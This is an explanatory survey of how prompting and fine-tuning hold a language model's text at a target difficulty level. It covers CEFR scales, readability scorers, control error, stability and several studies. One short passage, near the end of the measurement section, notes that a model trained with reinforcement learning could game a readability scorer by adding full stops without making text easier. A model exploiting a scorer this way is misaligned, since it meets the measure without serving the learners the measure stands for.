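# Fine-tuning and prompting as ways to hold a language model's text at a target level

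## Asking a model for a level, or training it to produce one

A language model can tell the same story in words suited to a young child or to a literary critic. Developers have two main ways of choosing the level. They can prompt the model, which means describing the level they want in the text they give it. They can also fine-tune it, which means changing the model itself by training it further on examples of text at known levels. Developers use both methods to control other measurable properties of text, such as length or formality, but most of the experiments concern difficulty.

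A chatbot that gives beginners practice in English conversation may have users who know very few words. Chinese children in the first four years of primary school have a vocabulary of about 600 words, according to an education ministry figure cited in *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot has to stay within that vocabulary throughout a conversation about topics such as food and holidays. *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on this kind of tutor, used practice conversations of twenty turns each. Even in a conversation that short, the learner may well change the subject or ask for advice that a fluent speaker would give in a long paragraph.

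### A scale of difficulty

Language teachers already use a proficiency scale, the Council of Europe's Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which has six levels from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. The CEFR grades people, using statements of what a person at each level can do, but researchers also apply it to texts, calling a text A1 if an A1 reader can follow it. In *From Tarzan to Tolkien*, Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024) reworked the official reading statements into descriptions of writing for use in prompts, and added rough vocabulary bands, which the official statements lack.

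| Level | Typical texts | Vocabulary band in Malik and colleagues' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Familiar names and very simple sentences, as on notices and posters | The 1,000 most common words |
| A2 | Menus, timetables, short personal letters | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| B1 | Everyday or job-related language; letters about events and feelings | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| B2 | Articles that argue a viewpoint; contemporary prose | 5,000 to 10,000 |
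| C1 | Long factual and literary texts; technical instructions | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| C2 | Virtually anything, including abstract or structurally complex writing | Esoteric technical language |

Differences between texts a few levels apart are easy to notice. Malik and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about a boy, Tom, who borrows a toy from his friend Lily. The A1 version begins "Tom takes Lily's toy truck. Lily loves this truck." In the C1 version, Lily owns "a striking vermilion toy truck, a miniature replica of a Mack Titan". But Malik and colleagues concede that for many texts, especially short ones, no consistent procedure can decide between two adjacent levels. This is a problem for a tutoring chatbot, since nearly all of its replies are short.

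The target attribute is the property that somebody wants to control. In these examples it is difficulty, and A1 is a target level. To check whether a text is at its target level, researchers use a scorer, which is a formula or trained model that assigns a level to the text. Some studies use scales other than the CEFR. Yuan and colleagues use four stages of Chinese schooling, and some studies of Japanese use the five levels of the official Japanese proficiency test, from N5 for beginners to N1.

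### How the level gets into the text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities depend on everything in the context, which is all the text available to the model at that moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the beginning of the reply under way. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the probability of a whole text under some condition as a product over its tokens. With a symbol added for the model's weights, the formula is

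$$P_\theta(X \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C)$$

Here *X* is the text, *x*ᵢ is its *i*-th token, *x*₍<ᵢ₎ are the tokens before it, and *C* is the condition, such as "write at level A1". The weights, θ, are the billions of numbers, set in training, that the model uses to turn a context into probabilities.

No single variable in the formula sets difficulty. A text comes out at A1 only if the model keeps producing common words and short sentences instead of rarer and longer ones, token after token. Prompting tries to bring this about by changing *C* without changing θ, while fine-tuning changes θ.

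In a chatbot, the condition usually goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) wrote two such prompts for a Japanese tutor. In the shorter one, they cast the model as a native speaker of about the learner's age and gave the learner's level in a word ("beginner"). They asked it to write replies that a person at that level could understand, stay on the learner's topic and let small mistakes pass. The longer prompt adds a description of what a beginner can follow, a six-turn sample dialogue and a list of expressions the learner knows, with an instruction to use those words or others no harder.

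The sample dialogue is a few-shot example, a sample of the desired output that the developer puts in the context for the model to imitate. A prompt with only instructions is zero-shot. In the standard form for conversations that Kogan and colleagues describe, each few-shot example is a whole conversation that ends with an instruction to reply at a certain level and a good reply at that level. Even a long example conversation therefore contains only one demonstration.

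All of these are forms of control signal, the part of the input that specifies the target level. The signal can be a word, a description, a number, or a special token created only for this purpose.

Fine-tuning a story-writing model like the one Malik and colleagues built starts with examples that each contain a request, a target level and a story at that level. Google Cloud, which sells fine-tuning as a service, says the process adjusts the model's weights to shrink the gap between its predictions and the examples. This makes the tokens of each example story more probable after its request and level, so a different story becomes more likely when the same request is marked A1 instead of C1. With enough examples, the model should learn how the level relates to style and apply that to stories outside the training set.

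Reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning in which the model produces its own texts, a scorer or other judge rewards the good ones, and training makes texts like those more probable. Best-of-N sampling involves no training at all: the developer has the model write N replies to the same prompt and keeps the one that scores closest to the target level. It exploits the randomness in the choice of tokens, and it works on top of either method, for N times the writing. (Malik and colleagues call it top-*k* sampling, a name that more often means limiting each choice of token to the *k* most probable ones.)

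### Why the default is too hard

Without an instruction about level, chat models write at something near the level of a native speaker. Jin and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both start from this observation. The most likely cause is the models' training text, most of which fluent adults wrote for other fluent adults. In a collection of 3.3 million Japanese web sentences that Jin and colleagues used for a different purpose, about 80 per cent are labelled with the hardest of the five Japanese levels and about 1 per cent with the easiest. No chat model learned from exactly this collection, but web text is a large part of the training data for all of them.

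The later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may add to the problem. Jin and colleagues suspect that it leaves models with fixed patterns of response, such as listing recommendations, and that these patterns bring back the near-native style. They suspected this after a tutor's replies grew longer once a learner began asking for tips on restaurants and skiing. Both explanations are plausible guesses rather than findings.

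A model's default level does no harm to fluent readers. Malik and colleagues say it fails language learners, young children and non-native speakers. Patients reading about a diagnosis and people reading a government letter have much the same need, though writers in those fields tend to measure difficulty in school grades. Among language learners, beginners have the most to gain and have received the least attention. Jin and colleagues point out that earlier studies found chatbots to be good conversation partners mainly for advanced speakers. They also note that one trial of difficulty control with 160 learners of English included nobody who said they were at A1 and very few at A2.

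### Cost, data and access

Prompting is the easier method to start with. It works on closed models, whose weights are not public, and it lets a developer change the level at once, even mid-conversation. Kogan and colleagues rely on this in their experiment, where any turn can come with a new request for any of the six levels.

Detailed instructions about level take up more of the model's context. Malik and colleagues' plain request for a story takes 109 tokens. Naming the target level brings it to 132, and describing all six levels with an example of each brings it to 2,206. Their fine-tuned models need only 110, because one extra token is enough to specify the level. A longer prompt adds its extra tokens to every call to the model, and in a chat every reply is a new call. Someone also has to write or find the examples for a few-shot prompt. Kogan and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and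 note that two members of their team happened to have the background for it, which many developers will not.

Fine-tuning shifts the work to before the model is used. The dataset can be small. Malik and colleagues used 2,000 stories, and Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 dialogue turns for each of their four levels. Getting text that is actually at the stated level is harder. Yuan and colleagues found no suitable conversations for Chinese schoolchildren, so they had two copies of a language model play teacher and pupil while software blocked every word outside the level's vocabulary list. The resulting dialogues contained grammatical errors and pointless repetition. A second model then rewrote them, the software checked the vocabulary again, and people reviewed what was left. Jin and colleagues observe that labelled dialogue of any kind is scarce for many languages.

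A developer also needs a model that can be fine-tuned. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose maker has published the weights. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several sizes of Google's Gemma 4 for customers who would rather rent a fine-tuning service. Developers can fine-tune a closed model only if the company that owns it allows this. Google Cloud offers fine-tuning for some of its closed Gemini models, and Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced it for one small Claude model through Amazon's cloud.

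OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning from its self-serve platform. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until their base models retire. A tutor fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, is due to stop working on 14 January 2027, about a week after its owner can no longer train a replacement there. A prompt is much easier to move to a new model, although the new model may respond to it differently.

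### The level stays in the prompt

Most fine-tuned systems also rely on prompting, though papers often compare the two methods side by side in a table. Malik and colleagues trained one model for all six CEFR levels, with the target level as a token after the request, so the user still chooses the level each time. A developer could in principle leave the level out of the prompt by training a separate model for each one. Yuan and colleagues' tutor has a system prompt with blanks for the level, the topic, the permitted grammar and the maximum number of words. Prompting can also produce the training data. GPT-4 wrote Malik and colleagues' 2,000 stories from a prompt describing the target level.

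So an experiment that compares prompting with fine-tuning mostly compares how a model responds to a control signal with and without special training in that signal. In the notation above, *C* can be the same in both cases and only θ differs.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a pupil at junior high school level describes finishing a big project alone and feeling proud. The untrained model replies that this is "a huge accomplishment" and asks about the pupil's "growth and capabilities", using three words above the level in two sentences. After fine-tuning on graded dialogues, the model's reply has one such word, "approach". After reinforcement learning it has none, but it ends with an odd question: "How does feeling proud make overcoming challenges feel more successful to you?" Yuan and colleagues chose this example themselves, so it is weak evidence about averages. It does give a fair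 picture of the size of the change, a few words per reply, and it shows that a reply can keep to a vocabulary list and still ask a child something strange.

Training also fixes which signals the model responds to. Jin and colleagues object that a developer must choose the difficulty levels before training and retrain the model to adjust it more finely to a particular learner. A learner with A2 vocabulary and B1 grammar falls between the settings of a six-level model. A developer can describe that learner in a one-sentence prompt, though a model that hasn't been fine-tuned may make little use of the description.

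## How the attribute, the control and its stability are measured

Whether prompting or fine-tuning looks better can depend on the scorer used to measure a text's level. Some scorers only count syllables and sentences, while others are trained on texts that language teachers have graded.

### Counting syllables and sentences

The Flesch–Kincaid grade formula estimates the US school grade a reader must have reached to understand an English text. Fishburne, Kincaid and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, worked it out for the US Navy's enlisted personnel. It needs only three counts:

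$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

For example, a practice dialogue for schoolchildren includes the line "Thank you for coming, Lily. Do you like meat?" The line has 9 words, 2 sentences and 11 syllables. Its average of 4.5 words per sentence contributes 1.76 to the grade, and its average of 1.22 syllables per word contributes 14.42. Subtracting 15.59 from the sum gives a grade of about 0.6, below the first year of school.

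A harder version might be "I appreciate your coming, Lily, and I was wondering whether you enjoy eating meat." This has 14 words, 1 sentence and 24 syllables, for a grade of 10.1. That is more than nine school years above the easier version, though many twelve-year-olds could follow it. Replacing "and" with a full stop lowers the grade to 7.8, although the reader still has to know "appreciate" and "wondering".

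The formula is more reliable on long passages, where unusual sentences average out. In a ten-word chat reply, replacing a one-syllable word with a four-syllable word raises the score by 3.5 grades.

The Flesch–Kincaid formula also does not account for meaning. *Ace-CEFR* (Kogan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "The cat is here", at A1, with "His ire is epic", at C1 or C2. Both sentences have four words and twelve letters, and the formula puts both below first grade.

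### Scorers trained on graded texts

Malik and colleagues built their scorer from about 2,700 CEFR-labelled English texts. They numbered the levels from 1 for A1 to 6 for C2 and fitted a linear regression, which predicts the level as a weighted sum of features. The features include the share of words in each frequency band, average sentence length, depth of grammatical structure and mix of parts of speech. On texts held back from training, the scorer had an R² of 0.8, meaning its predictions accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the labels. If those texts were spread evenly over the six levels, the typical error would be about three-quarters of a level.

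Inconsistent labels make a trained scorer inconsistent. Malik and colleagues compared three collections of graded texts and found that a scorer trained on any one of them did poorly on the other two, probably because the graders had interpreted the levels differently. As a check, they trained a second scorer on all three collections. On GPT-4's stories, its scores correlated with the original scorer's at 0.977. This is good evidence that the two scorers put stories in the same order, but weaker evidence that a story scored as A2 is really at A2, because the correlation would be the same if one scorer rated everything a full level higher.

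The passages in most graded collections are hundreds of words long, while a turn in a conversation averages about ten words. Kogan, Schumacher and colleagues therefore put together 890 short passages, averaging 12 words, and had at least two experienced language teachers or researchers rate each one. The raters mostly agreed, but in 8 per cent of cases their labels were more than one level apart. The team used half the passages to train scorers and half to test them.

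| Scorer | Mean squared error on the test passages |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, a large Google model from 2023, prompted without examples | 1.45 |
| Linear regression on word and sentence length | 0.81 |
| A human expert who was not one of the raters | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2-L with examples, separate prompts for words and phrases, and averaging over repeated runs | 0.48 |
| A small fine-tuned version of BERT, an older language model | 0.37 |

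Kogan and colleagues conclude that their best scorer is more accurate than a human expert, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the human. After training, they had raters recheck the labels for the 20 worst predictions of each of three models, in case the labels were wrong. They don't describe a similar check for the passages where the expert disagreed most with the labels. The fine-tuned scorer is still probably about as good as a single expert, and it takes a tenth of a second or less per passage, so a chatbot can run it on every turn.

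The raters labelled each passage with the level at which a learner could be expected to produce it, whereas Malik and colleagues' level descriptions concern reading. People usually understand more of a language than they can speak, so an A2 learner may have no trouble reading a passage that the raters labelled B1. An error of half a level therefore may not mean the same thing in the two studies.

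### An index of eleven features

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, avoided graded texts altogether. Their index, Dilaprix, is an average of eleven features of a reply:

- four readability formulas, including the Flesch–Kincaid grade;
- four measures of grammatical structure, such as how deeply phrases are nested inside one another;
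- the number of words in the reply;
- the share of words on a list of about 2,000 from elementary English textbooks, and the share on a longer list of 6,000.

These features have different units, so Xu and colleagues put each one on a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging. They took a collection of textbook dialogues and found the 5th percentile of each feature, α, and the 95th, β. A feature with value *x* then becomes

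$$\tau(x_i) = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\frac{x_i - \alpha_i}{\beta_i - \alpha_i},\, 0,\, 1\right), \qquad \text{Dilaprix} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=1}^{11} \tau(x_i)$$

where "clamp" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. If the 5th percentile for length were 6 words and the 95th were 36, a 9-word reply would get 0.1 for length. Three features are higher for easier text, namely the two word-list shares and one of the readability formulas, and for these Xu and colleagues subtract the result from 1.

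The line about Lily and meat scores 0.08, while a version in which the speaker wants "to delve into a gastronomical inquiry" scores 0.81. The scores are relative to the textbook dialogues, so 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular CEFR level or school grade. Xu and colleagues warn that the index would need changes for use on essays or reading passages.

To validate Dilaprix, Xu and colleagues asked three experts to pick the harder utterance in each of the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 utterances. They measured an utterance's difficulty as the share of its comparisons in which the experts picked it, averaged over the three. Dilaprix correlated with this measure at 0.950, while the experts correlated with one another at 0.935 on average. Xu and colleagues present the index as beating the agreement between experts, but an average of three people's judgments is less noisy than any one person's,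 so it is easier to correlate with. The result is still impressive. CEFR-SP, a scorer trained on graded sentences, correlated at 0.839 on the same utterances.

### The share of words above the learner's level

For a beginner, the most direct question is how many of the words are too hard. Jin and colleagues measure this with the Token Miss Rate:

$$\text{Token Miss Rate} = \frac{\text{tokens above the learner's level}}{\text{all tokens in the reply}}$$

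The rate is the share of a reply's tokens that are above the target level, so a 20-token reply with three such tokens has a rate of 15 per cent. For Japanese, Jin and colleagues reduce each token to its dictionary form and look it up in vocabulary lists for the five levels of the proficiency test. A word on none of the lists counts as understood, so a reply full of obscure words can get a rate that is too low. Text that is far too easy gets a perfect score of zero. This is harmless for a beginner's tutor, but it means the measure can't show whether a model can write at C1.

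Jin and colleagues tested the measure with six university students of Japanese. After each of the chatbot's replies, the students highlighted the words they hadn't understood and said whether they had understood the reply as a whole. The share of highlighted words correlated at 0.78 with failing to understand the reply. The correlation was 0.40 for control error and only −0.17 for JReadability, a Japanese counterpart of Flesch–Kincaid on which higher scores mean easier text.

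Jin and colleagues suggest that calculating the Token Miss Rate automatically could replace costly human evaluation. This goes further than their evidence. The rate that correlated at 0.78 came from the students' own highlights, and a student who has just highlighted half the words in a reply is unlikely to report understanding it. The automatic rate comes from vocabulary lists, and the 0.78 correlation doesn't measure how well that version predicts understanding.

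### Control error and control range

Malik and colleagues define control error as the squared distance between a text's score and the target. If the target is A2, which counts as 2, and the text scores 3.5, the control error is (3.5 − 2)² = 2.25. Because of the squaring, one text that misses by two levels counts as much as four texts that each miss by one.

Studies normally report an average over many texts. For texts written at the same target *t*, with scores *s* that average *s̄*, the average control error splits into two parts:

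$$\text{average of } (s - t)^2 = (\bar{s} - t)^2 + \text{variance of } s$$

This follows from writing *s* − *t* as (*s* − *s̄*) + (*s̄* − *t*), squaring it and averaging over the outputs. The cross term vanishes because the deviations of the scores from their own average add up to zero. This leaves the average of (*s* − *s̄*)², which measures how much the outputs vary, and the squared bias (*s̄* − *t*)², which measures how far off the method is on average.

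Suppose two tutors should both write at A2. One always writes at B1, so its bias is 1 and its variance is 0. The other writes half its replies at A1 and half at B1, so its average is right but its variance is 1. Both have a control error of 1, but a learner would experience them very differently. A developer can correct the first tutor by asking for a lower level than the one wanted, if a lower level exists. Changing the target won't help the second tutor, but best-of-N sampling might.

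A model that ignored the target and wrote everything halfway between B1 and B2 would have an average control error of 2.92 over the six levels, which gives a reference point for poor control. Its average signed error would still be zero, because its misses above and below the target would cancel.

Malik and colleagues estimate that the smallest error people notice is about 0.25, or half a level. They showed 13 volunteers pairs of generated stories and asked which story was more challenging. The volunteers picked the higher-scoring story more reliably as the gap between the scores grew. They were the researchers' peers and colleagues and presumably had excellent English. A beginner might well notice a smaller difference, since a few unknown words can make a story hard to follow.

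The measured control error also includes the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer's mean squared error is 0.37, a tutor that hit every target exactly, as judged by expert raters, would still have a measured control error of around 0.37. Random mistakes mostly cancel out when the level is averaged over hundreds of texts, but not when the errors are squared. Best-of-N sampling can push the measured error below the scorer's own error, partly by picking drafts that the scorer misjudges.

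Control range is the difference between the lowest and highest average levels that a method can produce. If a tutor's replies average 0.2 on Dilaprix at its easiest setting and 0.7 at its hardest, its control range is 0.5. A wide range is necessary for serving both beginners and advanced learners, but it doesn't show that the settings in between produce the intended levels. A method with a narrow range can still have a low control error if a study only tests levels inside that range.

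### When the text changes in other ways

A model asked for harder text may also make it longer or more formal. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure both the requested and the unrequested changes in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They give the model a text and a request to rewrite it, such as "make this harder to read". They score each text on reading difficulty (by the Flesch–Kincaid grade), formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and rescale each attribute so that the middle 95 per cent of their source texts runs from 0 to 1. Every text and every request is then a point in a four-dimensional space.

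The steering error is the straight-line distance between the target point and the point where the output lands. Chang and colleagues split it into an error along the direction of the request and an error at right angles to it, and divide each by a distance:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested direction}}{\text{distance requested}}$$

$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{error at right angles to the request}}{\text{distance actually moved}}$$

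In an example with only two attributes, difficulty and formality, a text starts at (0.3, 0.4). The user wants it harder but no more formal, so the target is (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.6). Difficulty is 0.1 below the target and formality is 0.2 above it, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. The user requested an increase of 0.4 in difficulty and the model fell 0.1 short, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The text moved by 0.3 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, a distance of 0.36, so the orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.36, or 0.55.

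An orthogonality of 0 means that the text moved straight along the requested line, and 1 means that all of the movement was sideways. It does not measure the size of the sideways change. If the model had returned a text at (0.31, 0.42), almost identical to the original, the orthogonality would have been 0.89, even though no reader would have noticed the extra formality. The steering error of 0.39 would show that the model had barely done what the user asked. The two parts are therefore best read alongside the total.

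Chang and colleagues use only rule-based scorers, because with a trained scorer they couldn't tell whether an error came from the model or from the scorer. As a result, their difficulty measure has all the weaknesses of the Flesch–Kincaid formula. They also sample requests evenly, so "more formal but shorter" comes up as often as "more formal and longer", although people ask for the second much more. Even sampling is a good way to find out what a model can't do, but a typical user would probably meet fewer failures than the averages suggest. A request for "slightly" harder text doesn't name a number, so they sort changes into bins before computing the errors to avoid penalising a model for a vague prompt.

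### Four meanings of stability

Researchers often say that one method gives more stable control than another, and they don't all mean the same thing.

| Kind of stability | What varies | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at a fixed setting | The random choice of tokens, and usually the topic | Standard deviation of the scores |
| Drift over turns | The position in the conversation | Change in the average score from early replies to late ones |
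| Sensitivity to wording | The phrasing of the same request | How far the average score moves between phrasings |
| Resistance to the partner | The level at which the other person writes | How far the model's level follows the partner's |

Xu and colleagues call the spread "stability". They calculate it across replies in different conversations, so part of it comes from differences in what the replies need to cover. In one task, the chatbot must explain why it likes drawing mountains and then ask Tom about drawing in the park, which would take even a perfectly controlled model more words than a greeting. To isolate the model's own randomness, a researcher would have to run the same conversation many times.

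Pooling all the replies in a conversation makes it easy to confuse spread with drift. Suppose one tutor's five replies score 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and another's have the same scores in a jumbled order. With a target of 2, both tutors have the same average, standard deviation and control error. But the first is drifting towards harder language and will probably be further from the target by the tenth reply, while the second is just erratic. Plotting the scores against the turn number, as Jin and colleagues did for their student study, shows the difference.

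In their tutoring experiment, Kogan and colleagues had the model continue conversations that people had written in advance, with 0 to 20 earlier turns. Every method gets the same history, which makes the comparison fair. But the model never builds on its own earlier replies, so this test wouldn't detect a tutor gradually copying its own mistakes. Kogan and colleagues say that a comparison in live conversations would be worthwhile, though harder to do fairly once the conversations diverge.

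Studies have measured sensitivity to wording less carefully. Malik and colleagues compare six prompts, but the longer ones contain more information about the levels, so the differences mostly show how much that information helps. Chang and colleagues add instructions, such as telling the model not to change anything else, but these also change what the prompt asks for. A clean test would word the same request in several ways and check whether the level of the text changed.

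Jin and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model keeps to its level whatever its partner writes. They had one language model play the student and another play the tutor, which was supposed to keep to its own level, and ran three conversations for each of the 25 combinations of student and tutor level. However, they chose the topics to suit the student's level, so a tutor set to beginner Japanese might face an expert student who also wanted to discuss the ethics of regenerative medicine. If the tutor's language became harder, the design can't show whether the student's style or the topic caused it.

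Evidence about one kind of stability shouldn't be taken as evidence about the others. For example, a small spread in single replies is very weak evidence that the text will still be at the target level by the twentieth turn of a conversation.

### What the scorers miss

The boundaries between adjacent levels are so vague that some researchers don't count an answer that is one level off as an error. Ahlers, Brunsmann and Schilling (2025), in *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models*, report an extra accuracy figure that counts such answers as correct. This is a reasonable allowance for disagreement between graders, but it can hide a complete failure to recognise a level. With a simple English prompt, the small Llama model they tested labelled all 25 of their A2 texts as B1, and the lenient measure counts all 25 answers as correct.

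Different scorers can also rank methods differently. Jin and colleagues used the Token Miss Rate, control error and JReadability to compare four ways of controlling a Japanese tutor. The same method, in which a small classifier adjusts the probability of each candidate token, came first on all three measures, but a different method came second on each. Their version of best-of-N sampling with GPT-4 had a lower Token Miss Rate than any of the prompts, but the worst control error of all ten configurations. It chose among five drafts by estimating the Token Miss Rate of each, so it was bound to look better on that measure than on control error, which it did not use.

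Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in what "difficulty" means. Malik and colleagues point out that C2 can describe either complicated or masterful writing, and a masterful text may be simple to read. Automatic scorers tend to reward long sentences and obscure words. In one of the C2 stories that GPT-4 wrote for their training data, a boy who takes his friend's staff has "surreptitiously appropriated" it. That wording gets a high score, but few good writers would use it.

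A text is not equally hard for every learner at the same level. Kogan and colleagues note that English shares many more words with French than with Arabic, so French and Arabic speakers will have difficulty with different parts of the text.

Idioms cause the opposite problem because they can be hard even when every word in them is easy. The expert raters gave the highest possible level to a passage beginning "Get off your high horse and lend me a hand". The regression on word and sentence length put it between B1 and B2, and even the fine-tuned scorer rated it almost a level and a half too low. A vocabulary list would also miss the difficulty, because a learner may know "high" and "horse" without understanding what the speaker wants.

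These weaknesses matter more when a scorer is used in training. Readability formulas work because, in ordinary writing, difficult texts tend to have longer words and sentences, but shortening the sentences doesn't necessarily make a text easier. Splitting "The road was wet, so the car slid" into "The road was wet. The car slid." lowers the score by 1.8 grades, but the reader now has to work out that the wet road caused the slide. A human editor might notice this, but a model trained on the formula's score gets no reward for keeping the "so".

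Malik and colleagues tried to limit this sort of exploitation. They left total text length out of their scorer's features so that a model trained with reinforcement learning couldn't reach its target level just by writing more or less. They also chose simple features to leave fewer quirks to exploit. But these features include average sentence length, so a model could still gain by adding full stops.

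A similar problem can arise without any training. In Kogan and colleagues' tutoring experiment, the same scorer labeled the earlier turns in the prompt and graded the model's reply. They chose this so that the examples and the grading would use the same standard. But if the scorer rates a certain kind of idiom as easy, the prompt will present such idioms as easy, and the model will get a better grade for using them.

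A model's outputs can be checked with a scorer that had no part in producing them. Xu and colleagues used CEFR-SP for this. They had trained their tutor on the eleven features that make up Dilaprix, so Dilaprix would not have been an independent check. If two scorers agree, the model is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of one, but both may underrate the difficulty of the same idioms. Finding out whether beginners can follow a reply still requires asking them. Only Jin and colleagues' study did so, with six participants.

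## What prompts achieve, and where they fall short

Naming a level in a prompt usually moves a model's text a long way toward that level. Hitting the level exactly is much harder, especially at the bottom of the scale or when the target is a number.

### Names, descriptions, examples and numbers

The shortest way to prompt for a target level is to name it, for example "A2", "beginner" or "formal". This works only if the model learned in training what such texts look like, which is likely for CEFR levels such as A2 because many textbooks and exam guides use them.

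An official description of a level gives details that the level's name leaves out. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) contains a typical set of these descriptions and uses them to rate texts. In that set, a reader at the lowest level is "picking up familiar names, words and basic phrases" and rereads as required. Because such descriptions are about the reader, the model still has to work out which words and sentences would suit that person.

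A model can also be given the reader's age. Di Maro, Origlia and colleagues (2026) tested this on health information, which has to reach people of very different backgrounds, in *Evaluating LLM Style Transfer Through Readability-Based Age Assessments*. They scored the answers with a readability formula, the Automated Readability Index, and asked experts whether the answers were accurate and suited the user's education. The models readily changed style once they had the user's age. But an answer with suitably short sentences can still give a patient bad advice, and Di Maro and colleagues conclude that the content still needs safety measures.

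A developer can also show the model examples, or list the features the text should have, such as short sentences and few subordinate clauses. These features are easy to check afterwards, but the model has to satisfy all of them at once while writing one token at a time, usually without a tool to count or parse the text. Many prompts combine signals, as in the series of increasingly detailed prompts that Malik and colleagues tested.

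A number is the most precise way to specify a target level, and often the hardest to follow. Many texts count as formal, but a text can miss "formality 0.6" by being too formal or not formal enough. The number also means little to anyone who hasn't seen how the scorer rates text. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, gives "She bought the book, then she went to the beach" as an example of text that is 75 per cent formal, and "Hey! Just went to the store." as an example of 50 per cent. A fluent speaker could tell which is more formal but could hardly guess the percentages. A model is in much the same position, because its training text contains plenty of writing that people call formal but probably very little labelled with this scorer's numbers.

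### Style and counting

Until a few years ago, most research on controlling language models concerned decoding, the step at which software picks the next token. A typical method uses a second model to estimate which candidate tokens will lead to text with the desired trait, such as a positive tone, and raises their probabilities. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared several such methods with prompting a model trained to follow instructions. To their surprise, prompting worked better on most tasks.

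One study tested ways to make Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model, continue a text in a positive way. When the prompt contained a one-sentence request, paid raters gave the continuations 8.11 out of 10 for positivity. Continuations produced with two decoding methods, FUDGE and NeuroLogic, scored 7.49 and 7.53. The first author's own continuations, used as the human baseline, scored 8.04. The differences are modest, but they favour prompting, which takes almost no work.

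The prompted model did less well on requests about structure. It wrote exactly two sentences 92 per cent of the time and kept to between one and five words 72 per cent of the time. It wrote exactly five words only 12 per cent of the time, and it never used exactly two verbs when asked to.

The result for verbs may be a measurement error. None of the three methods that Ashok and Póczos tested ever produced exactly one noun or exactly two verbs, yet all three avoided pronouns in every output. That would be remarkable in ordinary English, but a faulty checker that never found a noun, verb or pronoun would report the same results. The word counts don't show this pattern, so they are better evidence that exact numbers are difficult.

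Prompting for an exact word count was still unreliable in October 2026. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested thirteen models on six natural wordings of the same word-count requirement, a clean test that work on reading difficulty lacks. Compliance depended on the wording. In a comparison of six of the models, negative phrasing reduced compliance with an exact count but had no clear effect when the target was a range of 8 to 12 words. The count included headings and any framing text, so a ten-word answer introduced by "Here is your answer:" would have failed a ten-word requirement.

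### Five prompts for Arabic essays

Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026), in *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, added information about the level to a prompt in stages. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write Arabic essays on 161 topics. The topics ranged from "Describe your favorite day" for beginners to the importance of digital education for advanced learners.

Rabih and colleagues graded GPT-4o's essays against a profile of each CEFR level, which they built from 3,428 existing essays. The profiles contain more than 40 features, such as the number of adjectives and how deeply phrases are nested. Average sentence length, for instance, is 6 words in the A1 essays and about 19 in the C2 essays. They put all the features on a common scale and compared GPT-4o's average essay at each level with the matching profile using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two differ from the overall average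 in the same pattern, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. As a second check, they used a separate model trained on graded Arabic text to estimate the essays' reading difficulty.

| What the prompt contained | Similarity to the level profiles | Similarity on estimated reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Topic and name of the level | 0.74 | 0.83 |
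| Level, with guidance on grammar and style | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Level, with a list of words to include | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Level, with both the guidance and the words | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Simply naming the level in the prompt produced the largest gain. When the prompt gave only a topic, GPT-4o's essays scored 0.97 against the advanced profiles and −0.77 against the beginner profiles. A beginner's topic alone was not enough to produce beginner's language, which fits the earlier observation that chat models write for fluent readers by default.

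Guidance on grammar improved the match further. Part of this gain was built into the test, because Rabih and colleagues took the guidance from the same profiles they used for grading. The estimate of reading difficulty, a more independent check, also improved. But even a cosine similarity of 0.99 doesn't mean that the essays were at the right levels. The measure ignores the size of differences, so essays that varied only half as much as they should between A1 and C2 could still score 1.

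The word lists made the match to the profiles worse. The detailed results show that the best match came from the prompt with grammatical guidance and no word list, although Rabih and colleagues credit vocabulary constraints in the paper's abstract. They suggest that GPT-4o built its sentences around the required words, which made the grammar less natural. The design of the prompt may also have contributed, since a list of words to include doesn't rule out harder words, and the prompt with the list, unlike the simpler prompts, also included a request for an "engaging narrative".

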